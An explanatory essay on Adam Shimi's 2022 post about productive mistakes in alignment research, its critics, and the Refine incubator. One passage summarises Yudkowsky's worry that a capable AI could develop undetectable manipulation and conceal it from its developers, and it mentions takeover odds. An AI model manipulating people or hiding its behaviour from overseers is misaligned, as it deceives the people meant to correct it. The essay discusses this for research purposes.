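# Adam Shimi's "Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers": an argument about how alignment research should proceed

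## What does the post claim, and how does it argue for it?

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) is a short essay by Adam Shimi about how conceptual research on AI alignment makes progress. The alignment problem is how to make very capable AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. Some researchers work on it by running experiments on existing models. Conceptual researchers try to state the problem, clarify its main concepts or formulate solutions, mostly with arguments and mathematics.

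In 2022 much of that work appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss essays, and on LessWrong, a larger public forum about reasoning and AI that also carries those posts. Shimi had been an independent researcher interested mainly in epistemology, by which he means studying how researchers produce knowledge, drawing largely on the history and philosophy of science. Early that year he had written up two months of self-training in it as a series, *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*.

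By April 2022 he worked at Conjecture, a for-profit start-up in London that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded with venture capital. In its launch announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the company said it would focus on prosaic alignment, the attempt to align advanced AI built with broadly the machine-learning methods already in use. It also said that Shimi would manage outside conceptual researchers and that an incubator for new ones would follow. Conjecture's copy of his essay is dated 9 April, but LessWrong's *Practice & Philosophy of Science* index lists the forum version at 16:41 UTC on 7 April. The company announced itself on 8 April, according to LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* index.

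### Progress through partly right ideas

Shimi begins by admitting that he would not bet on any current proposal for solving the alignment problem, but he thinks the field is making progress and has a chance. He sees no contradiction because, in his view, research rarely advances through one clearly correct insight. Far more often, people build on ideas that looked unpromising, or study the structure of the problem itself, and later researchers correct those ideas, adapt them, and throw them away "except for a small bit". A productive mistake is an idea that is wrong or insufficient as a whole but yields a part, a tool or a piece of evidence that later work uses.

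Shimi's historical examples, each given a single clause, illustrate different routes to success. Copernicus's astronomy, he writes, at first predicted observations less well than the system it replaced. In chemistry, the theory of ions and the determination of basic molecular formulas came from combining several approaches, each of which had part of the answer. Computer science was a by-product of a dispute over the foundations of mathematics that he calls arid. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem demands, has in his telling advanced more by asking why some of its problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Someone running a research field would need different policies to encourage each of these routes.

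The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century planetary almanacs from the Copernican and Ptolemaic traditions with the planets' actual positions and found errors of about the same size, so "no better" describes Copernicus's predictions more accurately than Shimi's "worse". Copernicus had kept the ancient assumption that heavenly motions combine uniform circles, and he needed epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones, much as Ptolemy had. Accuracy improved greatly more than sixty years after his book of 1543, when Johannes Kepler, working from Tycho Brahe's observations, kept the Sun in its place and replaced the circles with ellipses.

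With that correction, the case supports Shimi's argument well. Only part of Copernicus's theory survived, and an astronomer who judged it by predictive accuracy alone would have had no reason to switch. But the theory also had merits that his contemporaries could see at the time. It explained why planets sometimes appear to reverse direction across the sky (the Earth overtakes them, or they overtake it), and it fixed the relative sizes of their orbits, which Ptolemy's system left open. The case is therefore a good argument against judging young ideas by a single measure, but it gives weaker support for backing ideas that look bad on every measure.

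### The phrase and its source

Shimi took his title phrase from mathematics. In a 1989 memoir, Goro Shimura wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimura envied this gift and tried to imitate it, but found that it was difficult to make good mistakes.

The best-known example is the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture. At a 1955 symposium in Japan, Taniyama posed problems suggesting that elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations, correspond to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. MacTutor's *Yutaka Taniyama*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, traces the later conjecture to two of these problems. The first statement was slightly incorrect, and Shimura and Taniyama worked to make it rigorous until 1957. The more precise version that Mazur (1991) identifies with the modern conjecture came after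 Taniyama's original problem. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to settle Fermat's last theorem, which had been open for more than 350 years.

The story is an excellent illustration of the value of an imperfect idea, but it fits Shimi's argument only loosely, for two reasons. Taniyama's central idea was right and his error was in the details, whereas Shimi wants to defend ideas that may be wrong as a whole. Shimura was also describing a rare personal talent, which he tried and failed to acquire even though he was an outstanding mathematician. Shimi turns it into advice for a whole field, and ends by urging researchers to make as many productive mistakes as they can. If good mistakes are as hard to make as Shimura found, a field that follows this advice may mostly produce unproductive ones.

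Shimi's second borrowing, from the start-up investor Paul Graham, is closer to a method. In *What Microsoft Is this the Altair Basic of?*, Graham (2015) observed that nearly all the most successful companies looked "lame" when they launched. Microsoft's first product was a version of the programming language Basic for the Altair, a 1970s hobbyist computer. Graham's other examples include sleeping on airbeds in strangers' homes and a new search engine when several already existed. Most people who hear such an idea look for the flaw. Graham instead asks what large thing it could be the beginning of, and takes it on himself to find an answer. He reports that there is often one the founders had not seen.

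Shimi carries this habit over to alignment. He goes through seven conceptual research programmes, and for each he states a doubt and then a reason to want more work on it. He expects researchers to redirect or abandon many of them. The nearest he comes to an entry requirement is noting that the people behind these programmes share a body of basic ideas. These include the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, and instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. They also include the fragility of value, the idea that a goal that omits one part of what people care about may lead to a very bad result. His defence of odd ideas is therefore limited to those from people who understand why the problem is hard.

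### Short deadlines

One objection is that science of this kind takes generations, and Shimi agrees that it has historically been far too slow for the time available. He puts that time at 5 to 15 years (2027 to 2037, counting from April 2022), the range in which many forecasters who expect advanced AI soon place most of their probability. He concludes that researchers should speed science up, since being slow does not make the work less necessary. He suggests finding out what held earlier sciences back and removing it. He also suggests studying how earlier scientists uncovered evidence that was already within reach, and using their methods to search faster.

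This is the least supported part of the essay. The need for this work does not show that anyone can do it several times faster than before, and Shimi names no field that people sped up on purpose by studying the history of science. He admits that he does not know whether researchers will "make it in time", but he thinks that if they do, it will be in this way and not by waiting for an obviously convincing approach.

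### Bits of evidence, and the ten copies

Shimi also responds to the proposal that the field should put its effort into finding ever more intelligent people. He replies that research needs the ability to reveal hidden "bits of evidence". He grants that this ability correlates with intelligence, but says that any one angle on a problem tends to give diminishing returns, so a field gains from having researchers who draw on different "streams" of evidence. He therefore rejects a question he describes as common in the field: which alignment researcher would you want ten copies of? Ten copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, and nobody is good at drawing evidence from every relevant stream.

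In information theory, a bit of evidence is the amount of information that halves the set of possible answers, if they all start out equally likely. With 1,024 candidates, one bit leaves 512, two bits leave 256, and ten bits leave one.

Shimi gives no numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an answer needs 10 bits, and that the first four researchers to work from a given angle find 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits in turn. Suppose also that a second angle is just as rich.

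| Who works on what | Bits found | Candidates left out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers on one angle | 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 | about 6 |
| Ten researchers on one angle | just under 8 | about 4 |
| Two researchers on each of two angles | (4 + 2) + (4 + 2) = 12 | 1, with 2 bits to spare |

The row with ten researchers represents the ten copies. The series 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on never reaches 8, so on these figures no number of copies would find the answer. Three people could find it if two took the first angle and one took the second.

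The result depends on two assumptions that Shimi does not spell out. The first is that the second angle does not repeat what the first has already shown. If a third of the second pair's 6 bits is repetition, the total falls from 12 to 10, which is just enough, and any further overlap leaves the group short. Splitting up still yields more than staying together until the overlap reaches three quarters, when both yield 7.5 bits. The second assumption is that the evidence from both angles is relevant to the question. If everything from the second angle concerns some neighbouring question instead, the split group has only 6 useful bits and would have done better to stay together.

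The second angle must also offer enough evidence. A third researcher on the first angle would find 1 bit, so moving the third and fourth researchers to the second angle helps only if the first researcher there can expect to find more than 1. The arithmetic also holds only if everyone reads the evidence correctly. A mistaken argument can rule out the right answer, and further bits then narrow the search to wrong answers. Shimi's case for variety is sound when angles are distinct, relevant and not much less informative than the ones in use. Researchers have to judge case by case whether a new idea in alignment meets those conditions, usually before the evidence is in.

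### Einstein and Poincaré

Shimi first discusses Einstein's special relativity as an apparent counterexample, a clean answer from a lone genius. He replies that even Einstein built on others' work: Maxwell's equations, Galileo's principle of relativity, and many failed attempts to unify mechanics with electromagnetism. Later, to support the claim that intelligence is not the bottleneck, Shimi contrasts Einstein with the mathematician Henri Poincaré. He says Einstein was clearly less of a mathematical genius than Poincaré but had a knack for revealing evidence hidden in what physicists already knew.

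Historians of physics still argue about this episode. Much of the mathematics was in print, or close to it, by mid-1905. Hendrik Lorentz had published the transformations that relate one moving observer's measurements of space and time to another's, and Poincaré was working out their mathematical properties. Weinstein (2025), in *Convergences and Divergences*, compares Poincaré's and Einstein's derivations of that year. Einstein derived the transformations from two principles: that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that the speed of light is constant. He did not need the ether, the medium that physicists supposed light to travel through. Weinstein argues that his version became the canonical form of the theory. Her account fits Shimi's argument because the two derivations, as she describes them, differ in their concepts and not in their mathematical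 power.

Other accounts differ. *Convergences and Divergences* discusses a book by Jean-Marc Ginoux, who credits Poincaré with having key mathematical structures of the theory before June 1905. *Comment on Galina Weinstein's article* (2025) disputes Weinstein's contrast between an Einstein who deduced the transformations and predecessors who took them as given, and asks how and why Lorentz developed his 1904 version. In *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025), Giacomini places the real revolution in Maxwell's electrodynamics and treats relativity as its necessary expression.

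None of these historians supports the picture of a solitary stroke of genius, so Shimi's first use of Einstein holds up. His second is less secure. Giacomini reads the theory as already implicit in Maxwell's, which leaves less for a special knack to explain. Even on Weinstein's reading, the episode compares only two exceptionally able people, so it cannot show how much intelligence matters across a field. The episode is also awkward for the essay as a whole, because the theory's two plain principles, from which the rest follows, come close to the "clearly correct insight" that Shimi says research seldom provides. His wording allows for this, since he says such moments are rare and depend on earlier confusion.

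### Omissions

Shimi offers no test for recognising a productive mistake before it proves productive. He expects most attempts to exploit strange analogies to produce "garbage", but adds that many brilliant ideas looked like garbage at first, or were. This doesn't tell a researcher which attempts to pursue. Graham's question doesn't provide such a test either. Graham says he sometimes fails to find an answer, especially when the idea is a made-up one, but he is struck by how often he finds one, and he once met a start-up that he thought could grow into three different Microsofts. A question that most ideas pass can't separate them very well. In terms of the earlier illustration, if nine ideas in ten pass, then passing provides at most about 0.15 bits in an idea's favour.

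He also doesn't require ideas to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation or proof could show them to be wrong. The history of Taniyama's conjecture suggests that falsifiability matters. Mathematicians have long disputed whether the credit belongs to Taniyama, to Shimura or to André Weil, who took up the problem in the 1960s. Michael Harris, a mathematician who has examined the dispute, thinks each attribution appeals to a different mathematical virtue, and he links the case for Weil to Karl Popper's doctrine that scientific claims must be falsifiable. If Harris is right, Taniyama's imperfect guess became lasting mathematics partly because Weil put it in a form that could be proved wrong. Shimi's essay doesn't mention Weil or this stage of the work.

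Shimi also does not discuss who should see the mistakes. Later researchers can correct or salvage an idea only if it reaches them, which seems to favour publishing early and widely. Yet *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, which appeared a day after his essay, commits the company to "non-disclosure-by-default", with an internal review before it shares any work. It cites concern about infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Leahy explained in the comments that serious work on prosaic alignment would almost certainly turn up ideas for making AI more capable, and that nobody can take such an idea back once it is out. The same announcement names the Alignment Forum as Conjecture's main outlet and promises regular posts there.

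## What was the post arguing against, and how strong are the objections?

When Shimi's essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, was telling his colleagues that they had almost no chance of success. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the problem. At the start of April 2022, a few days before the essay, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard.

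Shimi doesn't name Yudkowsky or MIRI. The connection is an inference from the essay's timing, Shimi's insistence that slow progress is no reason to despair, and an argument Shimi had joined five months earlier.

### Yudkowsky's pessimism

Yudkowsky criticized the field in a September 2021 chat with mostly anonymous guests, published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) He thought nearly everyone was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would be useless once AI far surpassed human intelligence. He said researchers like projects that they know will succeed and produce a paper, and that this rules out real research from the start. He expected more money to fund more of the same kind of work.

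Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He thought Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get there far too late. He said Paul Christiano, a leading theorist of prosaic alignment, was "trying to have real foundational ideas, and they're all wrong", but that something might go right with ten more people like him. So Yudkowsky, like Shimi, could value wrong ideas if they came from someone aiming at the centre of the problem. But he was also wishing for more copies of one researcher, a way of thinking that Shimi's essay rejects.

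Yudkowsky's technical worry is about training. Developers correct an AI system by labelling its bad outputs and adjusting the system to make them less likely. Suppose they train a weak system to stop manipulating people, using cases they can recognise. Yudkowsky expects this to work as a patch over a general ability to predict people and plan accordingly. When the system becomes much more capable, he predicts, the general ability will carry over without the patch, and the system will find kinds of manipulation that nobody can detect. Developers can't label that output as bad and retrain the system, because the output may already have killed them. He compares this to training an AI to say, in certain contexts, that 2 + 2 = 5. A far more intelligent version would probably work out from the rest of arithmetic that the answer is 4.

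One guest doubted this. The guest thought that designers watching for manipulation would probably catch it at weaker levels, and that a system good enough to be useful would need more fundamental corrections than a patch. Yudkowsky answered that concealment is also a useful strategy for a sufficiently intelligent system.

Another guest said that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky did not dispute that this works over decades, but he suspected that the guest was expecting more time and an easier problem than he was. He expected the crisis to arrive when the field had produced only papers about small problems. Shimi and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about how science usually advances and still disagree about the prospects for alignment. Shimi's historical cases don't bear on how many years are left.

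Yudkowsky didn't tell people to stop either. In April 2022 he proposed that they measure their work by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival, counting each doubling as one bit. These bits are different from the bits of evidence in Shimi's essay. If the odds were 1 to 1,000, ten doublings would make them about even, though Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each. He warned against treating a clever scheme as if it would work because the alternative is death. He argued that people who do this keep adding comfortable assumptions until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. Shimi doesn't make that mistake, since he wouldn't bet on any of the proposals he defends.

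### Cancer and ageing

Shimi had objected to Yudkowsky's view in the comments on the 2021 chat. He wrote that every researcher he knew outside a core group at MIRI thought prosaic alignment was possible, even if very hard, and that nobody had given a good argument that it was impossible. He also thought that MIRI's role in founding the field gave its opinion more weight than its arguments justified. He asked readers to imagine founders of cancer research who rule out any cure based on experiments and the study of cells, insist on a complete and very abstract mathematical model, and then announce that cancer is incurable because they find the model too hard to build.

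A commenter replied with a different analogy, in which Yudkowsky is worried about ageing and many people say they agree with him but then propose treating cancer with radiotherapy. He tries to tell them that this doesn't address ageing, which will kill everyone without a theoretical breakthrough. On this reading, the dispute is mostly about how hard the problem is and only partly about how good the existing techniques are.

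Shimi thought the opposite. He pointed out that people who work on ageing also use fairly ordinary techniques, and that Christiano and Evan Hubinger, whom he counted among MIRI's people, were tackling the core of the problem with current machine learning in mind. Other commenters noted that Yudkowsky had called success very unlikely, not impossible. Shimi later added a note that his comment expressed impressions and frustrations more than facts.

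The ageing analogy describes Yudkowsky's position more accurately, but it doesn't show that he is right. Cancer research helps with ageing to the extent that the two share mechanisms. The dispute is over whether today's AI systems share the relevant mechanisms with much more capable ones, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that settled it. One commenter suggested asking each person how likely a catastrophe would be if all deliberate alignment research stopped. If the answers differed widely, the disagreement would be largely about the problem rather than the techniques.

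Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that if Yudkowsky was pessimistic about many approaches at once and Shimi was optimistic about all of them, they had to disagree about something more basic. That remark best explains why Shimi might have written his essay. The essay presents a general view of how research succeeds, which may be where they disagree.

### One decisive attempt

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of the ways he expected alignment to fail. His central reason for pessimism was that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. He has not softened his view since, and on 4 May 2026 he posted *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people).

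Much of that essay is about space probes. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander knew nobody could repair it on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and collected in the feed lines over eleven months of flight, and ground tests had not reproduced those conditions.

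Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is worse in both respects. Any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that couldn't, and a system that reasons well will know whether it could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. He says he has never denied that people can learn from earlier systems, and NASA's knowledge is why the Mars Observer nearly worked. But he thinks people won't learn enough.

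Several critics have attacked the argument over the word "enough", which is a matter of degree. Christiano replied in 2022 that researchers could learn a lot from trial and error before the critical attempt. A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that its analogies can't establish how much will carry over from weak AI to strong AI. Yudkowsky uses Germany's 1940 invasion of France to show that a country may get only one try at a war, and another commenter noted that Germany also had only one try and succeeded. Having only one attempt makes a hard task much harder, but we can't infer from it how hard the task was to begin with.

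Others question whether the attempt has to be so abrupt. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places it at the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that each generation of AI could align a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so that no system has to align a vastly smarter one. But errors can accumulate under that plan. If each handover independently had a 95 per cent chance of preserving what matters, twenty in a row would have about a 36 per cent chance. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, estimated that three years of work with near-human AI before obvious superintelligence arrives would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

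None of this contradicts Shimi directly, because the mistakes he defends come before the decisive attempt, when a flawed proposal on the Alignment Forum kills nobody. But the argument raises the standard that early mistakes have to meet, since their lessons must hold for systems that nobody can safely test. Researchers reasoning about superintelligence have no equivalent of Brahe's observations, which Kepler could compare with his ellipses. A proof covers only the idealised system it describes, so researchers can make many mistakes without finding out which ones they were.

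### Variety and a fixed target

The comments under Shimi's essay were mostly friendly, and the most useful criticism came from people who shared his aims. One commenter agreed that if things go well, there will probably have been many different approaches, but warned against pursuing variety for its own sake. Ideally, the commenter argued, variety results from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way. If they aim at variety, they may abandon principled thinking too early and end up with a collection of wacky approaches, a mistake the commenter admitted making. The commenter still wanted institutions to support new approaches, because working on existing ones was so much easier.

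Another commenter expected Shimi to answer that ideas must at least come with a plausible story about reducing the risk of extinction. The first commenter agreed with Shimi that a grasp of the field's basic ideas is a good start, but pointed out that this describes the researcher and doesn't settle which ideas to pursue. Aiming for a complete solution and aiming for long shots both seemed wrong, and nobody in the thread offered a third target. This gap matters to anyone who wants to apply the essay, as Shimi soon would by running an incubator.

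The same commenter drew a sharper contrast between alignment research and the history of science. A historian can pick any important problem that somebody solved and trace the solution back to an unpromising idea, but alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem, and an idea that turns out to be useful for something else doesn't help them. Nobody in the thread replied to this either.

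Shimi's example of computer science is vulnerable here. The dispute over the foundations of mathematics led to computers, but it did not give mathematics the secure foundation that David Hilbert wanted. The story behind Shimi's title is a better example. Fermat's last theorem was a fixed target, and mathematicians proved it through a conjecture that Taniyama had not aimed at it, so work done for another purpose can help solve a specific problem. But Fermat's problem had no deadline, and mathematicians could take centuries to find the ideas they needed.

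### The ideas that failed

Shimi remarked that many brilliant ideas looked like garbage at first. A commenter replied that many bad ideas must have looked like garbage too, and asked whether the brilliant ones had anything recognisable in common, either in the ideas themselves or in the places and processes that produced them.

Shimi's evidence, like Graham's, comes from successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 ideas succeed and that 9 of those 10 looked like garbage at first. The lesson for a researcher depends on how many of the 990 failures also looked like garbage, and the histories leave those failures out.

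| Failures that looked like garbage | Success rate of ideas that looked like garbage | Success rate of ideas that looked good |
|---|---|---|
| 495 of 990 | 9 in 504 (1.8%) | 1 in 496 (0.2%) |
| 891 of 990 | 9 in 900 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| 970 of 990 | 9 in 979 (0.9%) | 1 in 21 (4.8%) |

All three rows have the same record of successes, but looking like garbage is a good sign in the top row, uninformative in the middle row, and a bad sign in the bottom row.

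Part of Shimi's argument still holds, because in every row a field that rejects whatever looks bad loses nine of its ten successes. Whether it should accept that loss depends on how much money or time each failure takes. In the bottom row, it would have to try about 109 bad-looking ideas for each success, compared with 21 good-looking ones. A start-up investor can afford those odds because one huge success pays for hundreds of failures, but a small field working to a short deadline can't spend its researchers' time as freely.

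Better evidence would come from listing ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out and then tracking all of them. The seven programmes Shimi defends are such a list, although it is short and he chose programmes he already found promising.

### Trying to prove it impossible

One commenter complained that Shimi had left out the possibility of discovering that a problem has no solution. Kurt Gödel, for example, proved that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic. Niels Abel completed the proof that no general formula using only ordinary arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. In computing, the CAP theorem shows that a database spread over several machines can't guarantee both consistent data and constant availability when the connections between them fail. The commenter argued that if everyone assumes alignment is solvable,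 this skews which research the field pursues, and that at least a few people should be trying to prove it isn't.

A second commenter objected that nobody had an impossibility proof against any of the approaches Shimi discusses. That is true, but it doesn't answer the request that people look for one. The first commenter then reported that Shimi was very open to impossibility arguments, although he hadn't written about this in the essay, and had sent over a classic paper on such proofs in distributed computing.

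Impossibility proofs fit Shimi's argument. He praises complexity theory for asking why problems are hard, and an impossibility proof is the most complete answer to that question. Such proofs also tend to be useful to people who still want a solution. Abel's theorem rules out one kind of formula for a polynomial's roots, but mathematicians can still calculate them to any accuracy. Database engineers use the CAP theorem to decide which guarantee to give up.

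Such a proof would need a precisely stated problem, as each of these examples had, and alignment researchers do not agree on a precise statement of theirs. A weaker result could also mislead. Later that month, another forum user asked for mathematical work showing that almost all AGIs are unsafe, in the sense that almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are irrational. A number picked at random from that range has zero probability of being rational, yet it is easy to choose a rational one deliberately, such as one half. Similarly, a theorem about almost all AGIs would be alarming if developers were choosing at random, but it wouldn't show that they couldn't build a safe one on purpose.

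### Ngo's test

Eighteen days after Shimi's essay, Richard Ngo (2022) proposed a stricter way to judge ideas in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*. He argued that solving a hard scientific problem usually takes a compelling insight. He wanted people who propose an alignment technique to say where the hard work happens, meaning which part is surprising or novel enough to suggest that the technique could succeed even if alignment is quite difficult. His historical examples included Darwin, Einstein and Alan Turing.

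Shimi liked having an explicit test, and he noticed that it favoured some theoretical work he would not have expected Ngo to support, which suggested that Ngo hadn't designed it to fit his existing opinions. But Shimi thought it was too strict. He predicted that the history of any great solution, traced back far enough, includes a crucial step that didn't look like the right kind of thing. A field that applied Ngo's test from the start would have rejected that step. Shimi called this an empirical claim and asked for counterexamples.

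Shimi also suspected that Ngo was judging with hindsight. An insight looks clean and powerful to people who already know the finished theory, but it may not have looked that way to its author's contemporaries. Shimi takes an example from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, on whose reading Galileo had to redefine rest and motion before a moving Earth made sense. That could have looked like changing the rules to an astronomer of the time. Ngo replied that he had not been judging finished theories, since Darwin's insight needed decades of further work.

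Ngo and Shimi then resolved most of their disagreement. Ngo called himself "a fan of productive mistakes" and wondered whether the problem was communication. He distinguished researchers who believe they have an insight that could plausibly solve alignment from those who have made little headway and are following the best lead they can find. Readers often can't tell the two groups apart, and Ngo said he would be happy if his post did no more than get people in the second group to say so. He was thinking of newcomers who read this work online and idealize its authors. Shimi agreed entirely with this version of the argument. He said he was suspicious of most claims to have found a path to alignment but excited by some of the same people's productive mistakes.

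They left open whether a researcher should use the test to decide what to work on. A commenter who broadly agreed with Ngo gave the most sensible answer. The commenter came to think that the test might not help in choosing directions, but would still use it to judge results. If someone announces a breakthrough that simply emerged from a lot of partial work, and nobody can give a compelling explanation of why it works, the commenter thought people should be sceptical. This approach allows productive mistakes early on but still requires clarity before anyone relies on the result.

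Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, rejected the premise. He wrote that alignment is an attempt to make something, and that engineers usually succeed at this by improving and combining many components. They solved the hard problem of spaceflight without any special insight, he argued, and it would be a mistake to ask which part solved it. His point weakens Ngo's test and supports Shimi's faith in partial progress. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, because the engineers who reached space could build another rocket after one exploded.

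## What happened when Shimi and Conjecture acted on the idea?

Four months after the essay appeared, Shimi opened Refine, an incubator meant to produce the variety of ideas the essay calls for. It ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks. Most training programmes placed newcomers under established researchers, who taught them to extend existing ideas. Shimi wanted people who would invent their own research agendas, radically different from existing ones.

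Shimi chose five participants: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They were to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and its bearing on alignment, then ten weeks generating ideas, writing them up and getting feedback. Shimi was the only mentor. He thought a generalist could see the strengths and flaws of almost any approach without steering people towards a favourite. Five established alignment researchers agreed to judge at least some of the output.

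### Zero out of five

A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi published *What I Learned Running Refine*, in which he scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its own target. Two participants were pursuing research ideas of their own that weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting researchers. The fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

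Shimi was still pleased with much of what happened. The participants had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, some of which excited him, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants now understood the problem deeply, though others were more negative. Some participants had been working on alignment before they arrived.

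Shimi blamed the result on not aiming hard enough at the program's goal. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, the two communities that already supplied most of the field's researchers, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He had also selected people who were weak in at least one trait that independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas or learning from mistakes. The teaching had relied on two of his own concepts, when participants needed to find flaws in models of alignment and survey the state of the art. It is hard to depart radically from existing approaches without knowing them well. His first call for applicants had promised a month of mapping those approaches, but by the time Refine began, the introduction was two weeks long and mostly about epistemology.

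Five people are too few to show much about the method. If one participant in ten would produce a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce none 59 per cent of the time. Finding no new agendas among five people is strong evidence only against success rates of about one half or more. The programme also had no comparison group. When a commenter asked whether similar programmes had published such figures, Shimi didn't know of any.

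In 2024 a commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi considered it more of a success than he did. The commenter thought it was a bit harsh to count only genuinely new directions, because even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce one and would more often produce variations on existing approaches. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether the participants seemed well on their way to a promising direction. Both commenters thought three months was too short.

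The participants' later work supports this more generous view. In 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Leake founded Orthogonal the same year to develop a plan for giving an AI a mathematically defined goal. Bricman proposed a way to publish tests of dangerous knowledge with the answers scrambled, so that anyone can check an answer without being shown the correct one. Linsefors, who had helped found the training programme AI Safety Camp years before Refine, published mathematical work in 2025 with Lucius Bushnaq on how a network can run many small circuits through the same neurons.

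Two new research organisations is a good result for a group of five. But neither agenda was entirely new, since Timaeus builds on a theory by the statistician Sumio Watanabe and Leake's plan develops an idea Christiano published in 2012. Most of the participants were also thinking about alignment before Refine, so they might have done much of this anyway.

Refine shows that one organiser failed to produce radically new ideas on demand in three months. This is weak evidence about Shimi's main claim, because salvaging the useful part of a flawed idea takes longer than a few weeks, and the idea doesn't have to be radically new.

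Shimi's doubts about the target itself are more damaging. *What I Learned Running Refine* argues that training new people to find new directions avoids the hardest question, what researchers concretely need to do to solve alignment, and leaves it to the next generation. He thought this could be the right choice if there were plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own. But he had one, and he thought he was worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it. He announced no further cohorts and went back to his epistemology team.

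Shimi was content to leave training to others, especially MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. He had shared his ideas about productive mistakes with its organisers, along with a basic reading list in the history of science, and expected them to use some of it. He thought the main thing MATS would not provide was outreach to people with very different backgrounds.

### Studying how research works

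The epistemology team consisted of Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. Its job was to carry out the essay's proposal for speeding up research.

The work started with how alignment might differ from earlier science. In June 2022, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) listed six simplifying assumptions that scientists and engineers often rely on without noticing.

| Assumption | How it helps elsewhere | Why it may fail for alignment |
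|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Bridge designers plan for a known range of loads | Nobody has found a useful limit on how strongly an AI could reshape the world |
| Direct access | Chemists can experiment on the substance itself | The systems that cause the most concern did not exist yet |
| Safe iteration | Apollo engineers tested parts until they stopped breaking | The first serious failure may be the last |
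| Relaxed ergodicity | Physicists can predict a gas by averaging over its possible states | Strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes likely |
| Closedness | Experimenters can isolate one effect from its surroundings | A capable system may exploit whatever the model leaves out |
| Newtonian response | A known push has a predictable effect | A system may reach the same end by another route, as a cancer can when a drug blocks only some of its signalling pathways |

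Other fields have to do without one or two of these. Geologists can't rerun the past, for example, and computer security experts can't assume that attackers will stick to the part of the system they have modelled. Shimi thinks alignment is unusual because all six may fail together, and because some failures make others worse. Without safe iteration, for instance, researchers can't wait for dangerous systems to arrive and then study them. He asks anyone who relies on one of the assumptions to defend it. He doesn't insist that all six are false, although Conjecture expected them all to fail by default.

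This list weakens the historical argument in the April essay. Shimi notes that the Moon landings depended on relentless testing and concludes that alignment researchers can't count on the same method. That also weakens Drexler's comparison with spaceflight. If Shimi is right, flawed ideas have been productive in the history of science under conditions that alignment research may not have.

In a later post, Shimi added some of the detail missing from the essay's case for variety. He distinguished four things that researchers can vary: the methods one person uses, the approaches to a given formulation of a problem, the formulations, and the problem itself. Most of his evidence came from Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of chemistry. Early nineteenth-century chemists could measure that water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. That ratio fits both the formula HO,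 if an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and H₂O, if it weighs sixteen times as much. Chemists defined atoms in several competing ways, using weights, gas volumes, electrolysis and the substitution of one element for another. By the 1860s, they had combined enough of the results to settle most of the formulas.

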